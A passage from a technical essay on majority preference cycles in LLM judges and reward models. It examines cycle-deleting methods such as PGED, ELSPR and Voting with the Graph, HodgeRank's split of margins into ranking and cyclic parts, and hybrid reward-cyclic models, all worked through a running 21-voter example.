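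These percentages count only cycles, but they are not shares of all triads. Jahan and colleagues test a triad only when the first two judgments form a chain. If the judge prefers B to A and B to C, they call the triad untestable, because no answer about A and C could create a cycle. A triad with a cycle always passes this filter. A transitive triad passes only when B happens to be the middle option, which is one time in three if the labels are arbitrary. If *c* is the share of all triads that are cyclic, then:

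violation rate among testable triads = 3*c* / (1 + 2*c*)

On that assumption, the three published rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads. A judge that chose at random would have a violation rate of 50% on the published measure and 25% as a share of all triads. The rate in *Close and Sort* is instead the share of whole comparison graphs with at least one cyclic triad.

The human preferences are also a poor reference for cycles. About 70% of the paper's evaluation sample comes from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. SHP-2 treats a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still scored higher. These scores, like the vulnerability scores in the St. Louis records, could never reveal a removed cycle.

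### How the method of judging affects cycles

Scoring answers separately prevents cycles only if each answer ends up with a single number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses the probabilities that a judge assigns to every possible score. If a judge assigns most of the probability to a 7 but some to a 4, those probabilities contain more information than the 7 alone.

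There are several ways to compare two such distributions. Comparing their means always gives a ranking. But an evaluator could also ask which answer would get the higher score more often if the judge drew one score for each, and this method can produce a cycle. Suppose the judge gives equal probability to these scores:

| Answer | Possible scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
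| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

P outscores Q in five of the nine combinations, Q outscores R in five, and R outscores P in five. Their mean scores are equal, so an evaluator who compared means would report a three-way tie. The judge's scores are the same either way, so the cycle comes entirely from how the evaluator compares them.

Accuracy gives an evaluator almost no reason to prefer one method over the other, though only comparing draws can produce cycles. Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known human preferences. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, comparing means was 88.0% accurate and comparing draws was 87.8%.

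As a judge, GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it compared two answers directly. Scoring the answers separately avoids cycles but would have lowered its accuracy. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with separate scoring (79.3%) than with direct comparison (74.2%).

Results also depend on when the evaluator combines the two orders. The evaluator can take a verdict in each order and record a tie if the two disagree, or average the probabilities from both orders before deciding, so that a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B that allowed ties, averaging first raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Taking separate verdicts produces more ties, so it could raise a judge's PNT without adding any cycles.

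Wang and colleagues found that asking for reasoning made severe position bias more common, whereas Xu and colleagues found that it made preferences more consistent when the order of the options changed. The studies used different models and measures, so an evaluator should test the judge in question both with and without reasoning.

### Several orderings inside one model

A judge may produce some cycles by switching between sensible points of view. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this idea with seven open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B from 2026. The models chose whom a runaway car should kill, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

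The study first checks whether one ordering plus random error could explain the answers. If it could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of this standard and compared the result with 1,000 simulated datasets that violated it only through sampling error. The shortfall was larger in the real answers than in the simulated ones for nearly all combinations of model and task.

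Answers can fail this test without containing a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, the answers fail even though the majorities rank A first, B second and C third. A failure therefore shows that a single noisy ordering can't explain the answers, but the test does not count cycles.

The proposed explanation is a mixture. Each time the model answers, it draws one of up to five orderings at random and then mostly follows it. If ordering *k* has weight *w*ₖ and gives item x the score *r*ₖ(x), then:

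probability of choosing x over y = sum over *k* of *w*ₖ × [*a*ₖ/2 + (1 − *a*ₖ) / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*ₖ(x) − *r*ₖ(y))))]

Here *a*ₖ is the chance that the model picks at random instead of using the ordering. With one ordering and no random picks, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The 21 people are an example of such a mixture. A language model that drew one of their three rankings, with probabilities 9/21, 6/21 and 6/21, and followed it exactly would prefer A to B 71% of the time, B to C 71% of the time, and C to A 57% of the time, reproducing the population's cycle. But if the first ranking's probability rose from 9/21 to 11/21, that ranking would decide every majority by itself, and the cycle would disappear. A model can therefore include all of a population's points of view and still remove its cycle by giving them the wrong weights.

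The fitted mixtures varied widely in their effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight and 5 when five share it equally. On the car dilemmas, this number was 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.85 for Qwen 3.6 35B and 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The researchers also hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers to them. The mixture usually predicted these answers at least as well as a single ordering did, and it helped most on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

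The evidence for mixtures is weaker than the evidence against a single ordering. On the half-lives, OLMo 3 7B missed the transitivity standard by one of the largest margins in the study, yet its fitted mixture had only one ordering, so mixing cannot explain that result. The value for DeepSeek-R1 14B is close to the maximum of five orderings, and in the researchers' tests on simulated data, their method recovered up to four orderings reliably but did worse with five. Since the prediction test compares mixtures only with single orderings, it can't rule out other explanations, such as a model that judges different pairs by different criteria. The researchers acknowledge that errors shared between related items could look like several orderings, and that nobody has independently checked the orderings the method found.

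A model can also produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 US cities in two of its orderings and 41st in another. City sizes and half-lives have a correct order, so any cycle in a model's answers to those questions must be an error. A cycle in its answers about jokes or moral dilemmas may not be an error, because people's majority preferences could also form a cycle.

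### Checking a judge's cycles against people's votes

Like the coefficient of consistency, a cycle rate can't show whether a judge represents a population unless the evaluator also knows the population's majorities on the same items. Xu and colleagues' figures don't include human majorities, so some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles may match real ones, and human majorities may be cyclic on some of the triads where its preferences are transitive.

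An evaluator needs enough human votes to identify the majority on all three pairs in each triad before sorting a judge's cycles into kept, reversed and added ones. If the true split on a pair is 12 to 9, five randomly chosen voters would give the wrong majority about 37% of the time.

Existing datasets often fail one of these requirements. The jokes in *Multiple latent orderings* come from a collection of 4,030. Each joke appeared in only 14 pairs, and five people judged each of those pairs. Among 50 jokes chosen at random, only about four of the 1,225 possible pairs would have any human votes, and there would almost certainly be no complete triad.

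MT-Bench, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, has better coverage. It contains six answers to each of 160 prompts, and people judged 1,814 of the 2,400 possible pairs. The researchers kept only the 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous, which is sensible for measuring accuracy but discards the divided pairs that a majority cycle requires.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's choices in the car dilemmas, is the most promising source. *Multiple latent orderings* uses human votes on the same 50 characters it showed to the seven models, although some pairs have more votes than others. It finds three orderings in the human votes, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest group of choices tends to protect children and pregnant women, and the next largest favors doctors, executives and other high-status people.

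Gemma 4 31B's single ordering has a correlation of 0.68 with the largest of the three human orderings and leaves out the other two. The correlation between whole orderings doesn't show whether this changes any majorities. If people followed each ordering exactly, the one with 59% of the weight would decide every pair and there would be no cycle for Gemma to remove. But the fitted orderings allow for error and indifference, so a strong minority preference could still outweigh a weak majority one on some pairs. To check for such changes, an evaluator would have to compute the human majority for each pair with enough votes and compare each complete triad with Gemma's answers.

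## Methods that delete cycles from AI judgments

Checking a judge's cycles against human majorities takes many votes. Several recent methods use no votes and instead treat cycles as errors, deleting judgments until no cycles remain. This can make a judge more accurate when it compares answers to a math problem. But when an arbiter is supposed to represent a population, deleting judgments can remove a majority preference that the arbiter identified correctly.

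### Combining several judges and breaking the cycles

PGED, short for Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising, takes pairwise judgments from several language models and returns one ranking. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, use three steps:

1. Add up the models' judgments on each pair of answers. The result is one graph whose arrows have weights.
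2. Delete arrows until no cycle remains, giving up as little total weight as possible. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so PGED builds an approximate order. It moves any answer that beats nothing to the end and any answer that loses to nothing to the front. When neither kind exists, it takes the answer whose wins most outweigh its losses and places it next from the front. It then deletes every arrow that points against the finished order.
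3. Rank each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

The second step has the same goal as the Kemeny ranking and gives the same result for the 21 people. With their margins as weights, E and then D go to the end, which leaves the cycle among A, B and C. A beats B by 9 and loses to C by 3, for a balance of +6, while B's balance is 0 and C's is −6. A therefore goes first, followed by B and C. PGED then deletes the only arrow against this order, C over A.

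No arrow now connects A and C, but A still beats B and B still beats C, so the third step ranks A above C. Deleting the majority for C over A therefore has the same effect on the ranking as reversing it. The output is A B C D E, the same as Arbiter 1's. The deletion doesn't repair anything, because 12 of the 21 people do prefer C to A.

Combining the models' judgments can create the cycle that the next step breaks. If three models rank the answers the way Condorcet's three voters did, their combined judgments form a cycle. All three arrows have the same weight, so a tie-breaking rule decides which answer comes first.

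In the main experiment, three small models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) chose the best of ten answers that a larger model, Qwen2-72B, had written to each question. Hu and colleagues report an average score over five benchmarks of 56.98 with cycles deleted, 54.87 without deletion, and 53.73 for majority voting. An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), reports the same score without deletion but 56.05 with it, so the gain from deleting cycles grew from 1.2 points to 2.1 between versions.

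### Filtering rewards and training data

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, apply a similar filter while training a language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and an LLM judge compares every pair. A win becomes an arrow, and a tie leaves the pair unconnected. The method orders the answers much as PGED does, but without weights, and deletes the arrows that point against that order. Each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows, and the model is trained on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning.

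The researchers trained Qwen3-14B this way on 1,000 prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The trained model scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 51.6% when the rewards were plain win rates. Both figures are averages of five runs that typically varied by about a point, so the difference is only about two standard errors. Still, the method had the best average rank across the seven scores the paper reports. AI models did all the scoring, so none of these results measures agreement with people.

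In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier still, by looking for strongly connected components in the judgments that developers use to train an evaluator model. Such a component is a largest possible set of items in which you can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. If there are no cycles, every item is its own component. The 21 people's majorities have three components: A, B and C together, then D, then E.

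Strongly connected components help identify suspect comparisons, because every arrow inside a component belongs to at least one cycle and no arrow between components belongs to any. ELSPR removes comparisons that make the data non-transitive and keeps the rest as training data. An evaluator trained on this smaller dataset reportedly contradicts itself less and separates competing systems more clearly.

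Treating every judgment in a component as suspect can flag far more judgments than are wrong, though. Arbiter 2's single mistake adds D to the component containing A, B and C, which raises the number of comparisons inside it from three to six. Two of the three new comparisons, A over D and B over D, are unanimous.

### The assumption that cycles are noise

All three methods make sense if a true ranking exists and cycles come mostly from errors in measuring it. Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that the true preferences are transitive. In their theorem, each model's graph is a copy of the true graph in which every arrow has the same chance of being reversed, independently of the others. If that chance is below one half, enough copies will reveal the true graph.

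For a complete ranking of *n* answers, their result simplifies to:

probability of recovering the ranking ≥ 1 − *n*(*n* − 1) × *e*^(−*N*ε²/2)

Here *N* is the number of models and ε is how far the error rate lies below one half. With ten answers and an error rate of 30%, the bound stays below zero until there are about 225 models. With the three models in the experiment it is below zero at any error rate, so the theorem can't explain the gain. (With 225 independent models, simple majorities would almost certainly form the true ranking anyway, and there would be nothing to delete.)

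*Voting with the Graph* gives a more useful argument for why cycles might point to errors. Suppose a judge wrongly ranks the tenth-best answer above the best. Each of the eight answers in between forms a cycle with those two if the judge compares it correctly with both. A correct judgment can be part of a cycle only if another judgment in that cycle is wrong. Judgments that belong to many cycles are therefore more likely to be wrong, at least when the mistake is between answers far apart in the ranking. A mistake between neighbors may not create a cycle, in which case the filter can't detect it.

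The researchers tested the argument on simulated judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, with eight to twelve answers. On average, 85.2% of the judgments the filter deleted were errors, compared with 20.1% of all judgments. This is good evidence that the filter works if its assumption is true, but it can't support the assumption, since every simulation started from a true ranking.

Even under that assumption, the filter can delete more correct judgments than wrong ones when lists are short. Suppose a judge compares three answers and is right 80% of the time on each pair. When its judgments form a cycle, there is an 80% chance that one of the three is wrong and a 20% chance that two are. Nothing in the cycle shows which judgments are wrong, so the one the filter deletes is wrong only 40% of the time.

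Liu, Zhang and colleagues are open about what they need. They list four conditions:

- The judge reflects the real preference more than half the time.
- There are at least four answers, and preferably eight or more.
- Cycles come mainly from random errors and not from genuine intransitivity.
- A true ranking exists.

They add that real preferences can be intransitive, for instance when one answer is more accurate and another more creative, in which case their method may discard valid judgments. They suggest comparing several judges or looking for the same circular pattern across many prompts, but leave both to future work.

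A population with a majority cycle violates the last two conditions. No true ranking underlies its majorities, and more careful counting would only confirm the cycle. The independence that Hu and colleagues' theorem requires also fails, because the 21 people form three blocs rather than scattering randomly around one order.

The case for ELSPR rests partly on the observation that people often disagree about open-ended tasks, so these tasks have no order that everybody accepts. This is a fair reason to call a single label unreliable, but an odd one for expecting a transitive answer, because majority cycles arise from disagreement.

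### What a filter does to the four arbiters

An evaluator can delete the fewest judgments needed to break every cycle in an arbiter's output, then rank the alternatives by the judgments that remain. The table shows the result for each of the four arbiters. If several sets of deletions tie for smallest, the table lists every possible result.

| Arbiter | Coefficient of consistency, before and after | Margin-weighted disagreement before | Margin-weighted disagreement after |
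|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter 1 | 1.0; 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Arbiter 2 | 0.6; 1.0 | 3 | 6 |
| Arbiter 3 | 0.8; 1.0 | 24 | 3, 27 or 33 |
| Arbiter 4 | 0.8; 1.0 | 21 | 12 or 18 |

Arbiter 2 is the worrying case. Its output contains the real cycle, A, B, C, and the added one, A, D, C. Both cycles include the arrow C over A, and deleting it is the only way to break both with a single deletion. A filter that looks for the smallest set of arrows to delete will therefore remove C over A, which the arbiter had right, and keep D over C, which it had wrong.

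The resulting ranking is A B D C E. C belongs to the population's top cycle but now ranks fourth, below an alternative that it beats. The arbiter's disagreement with the population has doubled, but an evaluator who looked only at consistency would call this a success, because the consistency coefficient has risen from 0.6 to a perfect 1.0.

The reasoning in *Voting with the Graph* leads to the same wrong deletion. C over A is in two cyclic triads and every other arrow is in at most one, so it looks like the most likely error.

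The filter makes Arbiter 4 more accurate whichever arrow it removes. Arbiter 4 had all three majorities in the cycle backwards, and any ranking of A, B and C that breaks its cycle gets one of them right. The filter could make Arbiter 3 more or less accurate. Arbiter 3's false cycle consists of B over C, C over D and D over B, and only D over B is a mistake. Without weights, the filter has no basis for removing that judgment rather than one of the other two.

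Arbiter 1 passes through unchanged. It had already removed the population's cycle, and a method that searches for cycles can't find a missing one.

### Where deleting cycles helps

These methods can still be useful. When an LLM judge compares computer programs that either pass their tests or fail, no real cycle is possible. Hu and colleagues found that even GPT-4o's judgments of ten answers contained a cycle on 64% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. At least one judgment in each of those cycles must be wrong or an arbitrary choice between equally good programs. When Qwen2-72B was the only judge, deleting its cycles raised the share of problems for which it picked a working program from 60.97% to 68.90%.

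On AlpacaEval, where many instructions have no single right answer, the same judge's score rose only from 31.04 to 31.17. But the other results don't suggest that filtering helps only where right answers exist. Mistral-7B gained more on AlpacaEval (2.2 points) than on HumanEval (1.5), and on MATH, where every problem has a correct answer, none of the four judges gained as much as one point on its own.

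Deleting cycles can also help an arbiter of preferences, provided that the population's majorities form a ranking. If two people swap A and C, as in the earlier case, A beats C by 11 to 10. Arbiter 2's output now contains two mistakes, C over A and D over C, and its margin-weighted disagreement is 4. The filter makes the same deletion as before, but this time the disagreement falls to 3. The arbiter's output is the same in both cases, so whether the deletion is right depends on those two people's preferences, which the filter doesn't use.

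The rate of cycles was a poor guide to accuracy in Jahan and colleagues' tests. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried four prompts for one judge, the most accurate prompt also produced the most cycles. It agreed with the reference answers 85.7% of the time and produced a cycle in 6.7% of cases, while the least accurate prompt agreed 76.8% of the time and had the fewest cycles, at 2.3%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to cautious prompts yielding more ties, which leave fewer arrows to form a cycle.

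### Checking the deleted judgments against people

New human votes on the deleted pairs would show which situation an evaluator is in. Yu and colleagues come closest to this. Their human annotators agreed with one another on 34.4% of the data that ELSPR discarded and 52.6% of the data it kept. The model agreed with the annotators on 51.2% of the discarded data and 80.6% of the rest. Yu and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the discarded data were poor.

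But a genuine cycle would produce the same pattern. If you discarded the three pairs in the 21 people's cycle, two people chosen at random would agree on a discarded pair 54% of the time and on one of the other seven pairs 93% of the time. An arbiter that made no mistakes, matching the majority on every pair, would agree with a random person 67% of the time on the discarded pairs and 94% of the time on the others.

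The 51.2% is some evidence of noise. If the annotators were choosing between two answers, it is close to what coin flips would give, and lower than the 67% in the example. But a real cycle with very narrow majorities would look much the same.

A better test is to find the majority on each deleted pair instead of measuring how often individuals agree. If cycles are mostly noise, new majorities should contradict the deleted judgments far more often than the ones the filter kept. In the simulations in *Voting with the Graph*, about 76% of deleted judgments were errors when there were eight answers, which suggests how often to expect contradictions. If the majorities contradict deleted and kept judgments at about the same rate, the filter does no better than deleting at random.

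The evaluator also needs votes on the other two pairs in each broken triad. If all three majorities match the judge's original answers, the filter has removed a real cycle. If the majorities form a ranking, the evaluator can use the votes to check whether the filter deleted one of the judge's mistakes.

Having the same people vote on all three pairs helps, because circular answers from many individuals would point to careless voting or nearly identical options. Asking the judge again is cheaper, but it can't distinguish a real majority from a persistent bias.

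## Splitting margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part

An evaluator can measure how much of the population's preference a ranking leaves out, instead of deleting the judgments that conflict with it. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, split margins into a part that comes from giving each alternative a score and a part made up of cycles, a method now known as HodgeRank. They warn that the cyclic part may be a real feature of people's preferences and not just noise.

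The size of the cyclic part could show that an arbiter has weakened a cycle without removing it, which a count of cyclic triads can't do. But a large cyclic part doesn't mean that the majorities form a cycle.

### Scores plus a circulation

Take only A, B and C from the example with 21 people, and give them scores of 2, 0 and −2. The scores predict that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 4. Compare this with the actual margins:

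| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B over C | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| C over A | 3 | −4 | 7 |

The remainder is 7 for every pair, in the same direction around the loop. It favors no alternative overall, since each gains 7 against one opponent and loses 7 to the other. The majorities form a cycle because this circulation of 7 outweighs the 4-point lead that the scores give A over C.

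With more alternatives, let *v*(x, y) be the signed margin, which is positive if the majority prefers x and negative if it prefers y. HodgeRank chooses the scores *s* that make this total as small as possible, counting each pair once:

sum of (*v*(x, y) − (*s*(x) − *s*(y)))²

If the same number of people compare every pair, the best scores are simple averages:

*s*(x) = (sum of x's signed margins against all the others) / *n*

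This score is the Borda count on a different scale, so unlike Kemeny's rule it requires no search. A's signed margins against the other four alternatives are 9, −3, 21 and 21, which add up to 48, so its score is 48/5 = 9.6. The other scores are 8.4 (B), 3.6 (C), −4.8 (D) and −16.8 (E). The resulting order is A B C D E, the same as Arbiter 1's.

| Pair | Signed margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
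|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 9 | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| A over C | −3 | 6.0 | −9.0 |
| A over D | 21 | 14.4 | 6.6 |
| A over E | 21 | 26.4 | −5.4 |
| B over C | 9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| B over D | 21 | 13.2 | 7.8 |
| B over E | 21 | 25.2 | −4.2 |
| C over D | 3 | 8.4 | −5.4 |
| C over E | 21 | 20.4 | 0.6 |
| D over E | 21 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

The remainders are the cyclic part. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) explains the same split using only linear algebra, and compares the cyclic part to a flow in which as much enters each point as leaves it. For A, the remainders 7.8, −9.0, 6.6 and −5.4 add up to zero, as do those for each of the other four alternatives.

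The squares of the two parts add up exactly to the squares of the margins, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Here the squared margins total 2,826, with 2,404.8 from the ranking part and 421.2, or about 15%, from the cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues call the cyclic part's share the cyclicity ratio. With only A, B and C, the ratio was 86% (147 out of 171), so adding D and E lowers it considerably.

The full method has a third part, called harmonic, for circulation around longer loops that complete triads can't account for. Such circulation requires missing pairs, so when every pair has an answer, the harmonic part is zero whatever people prefer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a small harmonic part means the ranking is reliable for alternatives that are far apart, even if the order of close neighbors is in doubt, but that inference doesn't work with complete data.

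### Curl and majority cycles

The curl of a triad is the sum of its three signed margins, taken in order around the circle. For A, B and C, it is 9 + 9 + 3 = 21. For A, D and E, it is 21 + 21 − 21 = 21, because A beats D, D beats E, and E loses to A. Both triads have a curl of 21, but the first is a majority cycle, while all 21 people rank the second in the order A, D, E.

This happens because each person's ranking agrees with either two of the three arrows around a triad or one, and so adds 1 to the curl or subtracts 1. The rankings A B C, B C A and C A B all add 1, since they go around the circle in the same direction from different starting points. Curl is therefore the number of people who go around one way minus the number who go around the other way, wherever they start. The 21 people go around A, B and C from three different starting points, which produces a cycle, but they all rank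 A, D and E in the same order.

With complete data, the size of the cyclic part equals the sum of the squared curls of all the triads, divided by the number of alternatives. For the 21 people, that is 2,106 / 5 = 421.2. The only triad with a real cycle contributes 441 of the 2,106, or 21%, and the nine transitive triads contribute the rest.

A unanimous population can have a larger cyclic part than one with a cycle. If all 21 people ranked the alternatives A B C D E, every margin would be 21 and the cyclic part would be 20% of the total, compared with 15% in the real example. For a unanimous ranking of *n* alternatives, the share is (*n* − 2)/(3*n*), which approaches a third as *n* grows.

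The cyclic part measures whether margins add up. If A beats D by 21 and D beats E by 21, consistent scores would require a margin of 42 for A over E, but there are only 21 people. Adding up makes sense for some data, such as the exchange rates between seven currencies in another of Jiang and colleagues' examples. Once converted to logarithms, those rates have no cyclic part, so nobody could profit by changing money around a loop. There is no similar reason for vote margins to add up. Jiang and colleagues themselves distinguish intransitivity, which is about order, from the inconsistency they measure, which is about amounts.

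The three margins in a majority cycle all point the same way around, so the cycle always has a nonzero curl. A population whose cyclic part is zero therefore has no majority cycles.

### Six films on Netflix

The same caution applies to the paper's main example, which uses ratings that Netflix released for a prediction contest. Some films' average ratings rose or fell over the 74 months of data, so Jiang and colleagues compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They chose six films with ratings in every month. For each pair, they subtracted the share of customers who rated the first film lower from the share who rated it higher. This difference is the margin expressed as a fraction.

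The resulting order was *Shakespeare in Love*, *October Sky*, *Witness*, *Interview with the Vampire*, *Dune* and *The Waterboy*. The cyclicity ratio was 0.30. When the researchers used the average difference in stars instead, it was 0.77, so the result depends heavily on how the evaluator measures strength of preference. (A third method has a printed ratio of 1.15, which is impossible for a share, and the paper doesn't explain it.)

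A ratio of 0.30 doesn't show that any majorities were cyclic, because even a unanimous ranking of six films would give 0.22 when every pair has equal weight.

To find the doubtful parts of the ranking, Jiang and colleagues divided each triad's curl by three times the difference in score between two of its films. An absolute value above 1 means the circulation is larger than the gap between the scores. Only two triads exceeded 1, and both included *Witness* and *October Sky*, with either *The Waterboy* (3.60) or *Interview with the Vampire* (4.13) as the third film. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the order of those two films, which also changed with the method of comparison, should not be trusted.

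That advice is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of a cycle. The two films' scores were 0.107 and 0.111, so even a tiny circulation would be large relative to the difference between them. Among the 21 people, the same calculation for A and B in the triad A, B, D gives 9 / (3 × 1.2) = 2.5, even though those three majorities are transitive.

### Comparing the cyclic parts of a population and an arbiter

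To use HodgeRank on an arbiter, the evaluator needs the strength of each preference as well as the winner. If the arbiter names only winners, every margin is 1 or −1. Jiang and colleagues note that a cyclic triad then has a curl of size 3 and any other triad has a curl of size 1. The size of the cyclic part therefore depends only on the number of cyclic triads and adds no information beyond the coefficient of consistency.

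The arbiter's strengths must also measure the same thing as the population's margins. An arbiter that gives a 90% probability to "A" may be 90% sure that most people prefer A, rather than predicting that 90% of people do. Asking it how many of the 21 people would choose each alternative gives comparable numbers more directly.

With both sets of remainders, write *R* for the population's and *R*′ for the arbiter's. The evaluator can then calculate two figures:

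- retained circulation, *K* = (sum of *R* × *R*′) / (sum of *R*²)
- new circulation = (sum of *R*′²) − *K*² × (sum of *R*²)

*K* is 1 if the arbiter keeps the population's circulation at full strength, 0 if it keeps none, and −1 if it exactly reverses that circulation. New circulation is what remains of the arbiter's cyclic part after removing the portion that matches the population's pattern.

These figures can reveal errors that comparing winners misses. Suppose an arbiter considers only A, B and C, and predicts that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 3. It gets all three winners right and keeps the cycle, but its margins for the first two contests are much too small. Its circulation is 3 instead of 7, so *K* is 3/7, or about 0.43.

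Another arbiter predicts margins of 9 for A over B, 9 for B over C, and 3 for A over C. Its circulation is 5, so *K* is 0.71, which is better than the *K* of the arbiter that was right about every majority. Yet this arbiter removes the cycle, because its ranking scores put A 8 points ahead of C and a circulation of 5 is too small to reverse that lead.

The same problem occurs with five alternatives. In the next table, each of the four arbiters gives margins of the correct size, but in the direction of its own judgments. The "cautious arbiter" matches every majority but gives a margin of 3 for all three pairs in the cycle.

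| Source of the margins | Size of cyclic part | Retained (*K*) | New circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 421.2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cautious arbiter | 334.8 | 0.83 | 45.3 |
| Arbiter 1 | 334.8 | 0.87 | 14.7 |
| Arbiter 2 | 507.6 | 1.08 | 19.1 |
| Arbiter 3 | 738.0 | 0.09 | 734.3 |
| Arbiter 4 | 507.6 | 0.36 | 453.3 |

The size of the cyclic part separates Arbiter 1 from Arbiter 2, as the coefficient of consistency did. But Arbiter 1 retains 87% of the circulation even though it removes the only cycle, and it again beats the cautious arbiter, which kept the cycle. Arbiter 4 has a positive *K* even though it reverses the cycle, because most of the population's circulation comes from other triads.

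It is more useful to sort the triads into kept, reversed, removed and added cycles first, then use curl only to grade the cyclic ones. The cautious arbiter keeps the A, B, C cycle but weakens it, lowering its curl from 21 to 9. Arbiter 1 removes the cycle, so its curl of 15 on that triad doesn't matter.

Strengths can also reveal some errors without any data from the population. McGarvey's proof shows that every pattern of arrows can come from some group of voters, but it doesn't cover every set of margins. Each person's ranking raises or lowers a triad's curl by exactly 1, so 21 people can't produce a curl above 21. Arbiter 2's false cycle, in which A beats D by 21, D beats C by 3, and C beats A by 3, has a curl of 27, so no 21 people with rankings could have produced it.

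### Log-odds and unanimous votes

An alternative is to replace each margin with the log-odds, ln(people for / people against). Jiang and colleagues list this among four ways to measure strength of preference and link it to the Bradley-Terry model. The advantage is that preferences that follow that model exactly have no cyclic part. For example, suppose people prefer A to B by 2 to 1, B to C by 2 to 1, and A to C by 4 to 1. The log-odds have no curl, because ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4. The margins, as fractions of the voters, are 1/3, 1/3 and 3/5, so their curl is 1/3 + 1/3 − 3/5, or about 0.07.

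A unanimous vote, such as 21 to 0, has infinite log-odds, which can leave the curl undefined. In the example, six of the ten pairs are unanimous, and the curl of A, D and E would be infinity plus infinity minus infinity.

The usual remedy is to add a small number of imaginary votes to each side. With half a vote added, the curl is about 2.0 for the real cycle A, B, C and about 3.8 for the unanimous triad A, D, E. The two were equal with ordinary margins, so log-odds make the unanimous triad look more cyclic than the real cycle. The real cycle's share of the cyclic part also falls from 21% to about 7%. A smaller addition would widen the gap, and the votes don't determine how large the addition should be. Log-odds also performed poorly on the Netflix films, and Jiang and colleagues left those results out.

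### Reward models with a cyclic component

The same split can be built into a reward model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which predicts the log-odds that people prefer response x to response y as:

*r*(x) − *r*(y) + *c*(x, y)

Here *r* is an ordinary reward score, and *c* is a component that changes sign when x and y are swapped. Unlike a standard reward model, HRC can therefore predict a cycle.

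The second component comes from an earlier design, the General Preference Model (GPM), which has no separate score. In its simplest version, GPM represents each response as an arrow on a plane, and one response beats another if the second arrow lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from the first. Three arrows a third of a turn apart form a cycle. But no fourth arrow can beat all three, because they would all have to lie within the same half turn. GPM can represent such a winner if each response has four numbers instead of two. HRC does it more simply, by giving the winner a high enough score. (Huang and colleagues also claim that some cycles defeat GPM at any fixed size. Their example doesn't show this, because it fixes where the cycle's members lie, and a different arrangement would leave room for a winner.)

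To test this, they built artificial preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each prompt has four responses, rated separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They chose three responses and three qualities so that the first response beat the second on one quality, the second beat the third on another, and the third beat the first on the last. In a second dataset, they added a fourth response that beat the other three on all the chosen qualities.

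On the second dataset, the models learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as they identified the dominant response, then toward 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner than the four-number GPM and ended with higher accuracy, while the two-number GPM failed to learn the cycle. The paper gives only these approximate figures. A model that uses only scores could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

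These cycles come from judging each pair by a different quality, not from votes. The experiment shows that HRC can learn a cycle in its training data, which is necessary but not sufficient for representing a population faithfully.

Huang and colleagues also trained the models on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, which asks a reward model to pick out good answers from bad ones. The table shows the average accuracy of the best version of each design:

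| Reward model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| HRC | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The gains are small, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs. It emphasizes questions with several equally good answers, where HRC scored 74.51% with Llama and both other designs scored 73.53%. All the percentages in that category are consistent with a set of 102 questions, which would make the difference a single question.

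The paper's tests of whole language models are no better as evidence about cycles. The method that did best on AlpacaEval gave the cyclic component much less weight than the scores in all three training rounds. By the paper's formula, the cyclic component's weight rose from 0 to 0.29 to 0.42, while the scores' weight was always above 1.5.

None of the experiments tests whether HRC predicts cycles where none exist. Both artificial datasets contain a cycle in every example, and RewardBench 2 measures accuracy without checking whether a model's preferences are transitive. HRC could predict a false cycle when three responses have nearly equal scores, because even a weak cyclic component can then decide all three pairs. One could test this by training HRC on UltraFeedback preferences that compare every pair on the same quality, so that no cycles exist, and counting the cycles in its predictions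 on new prompts.

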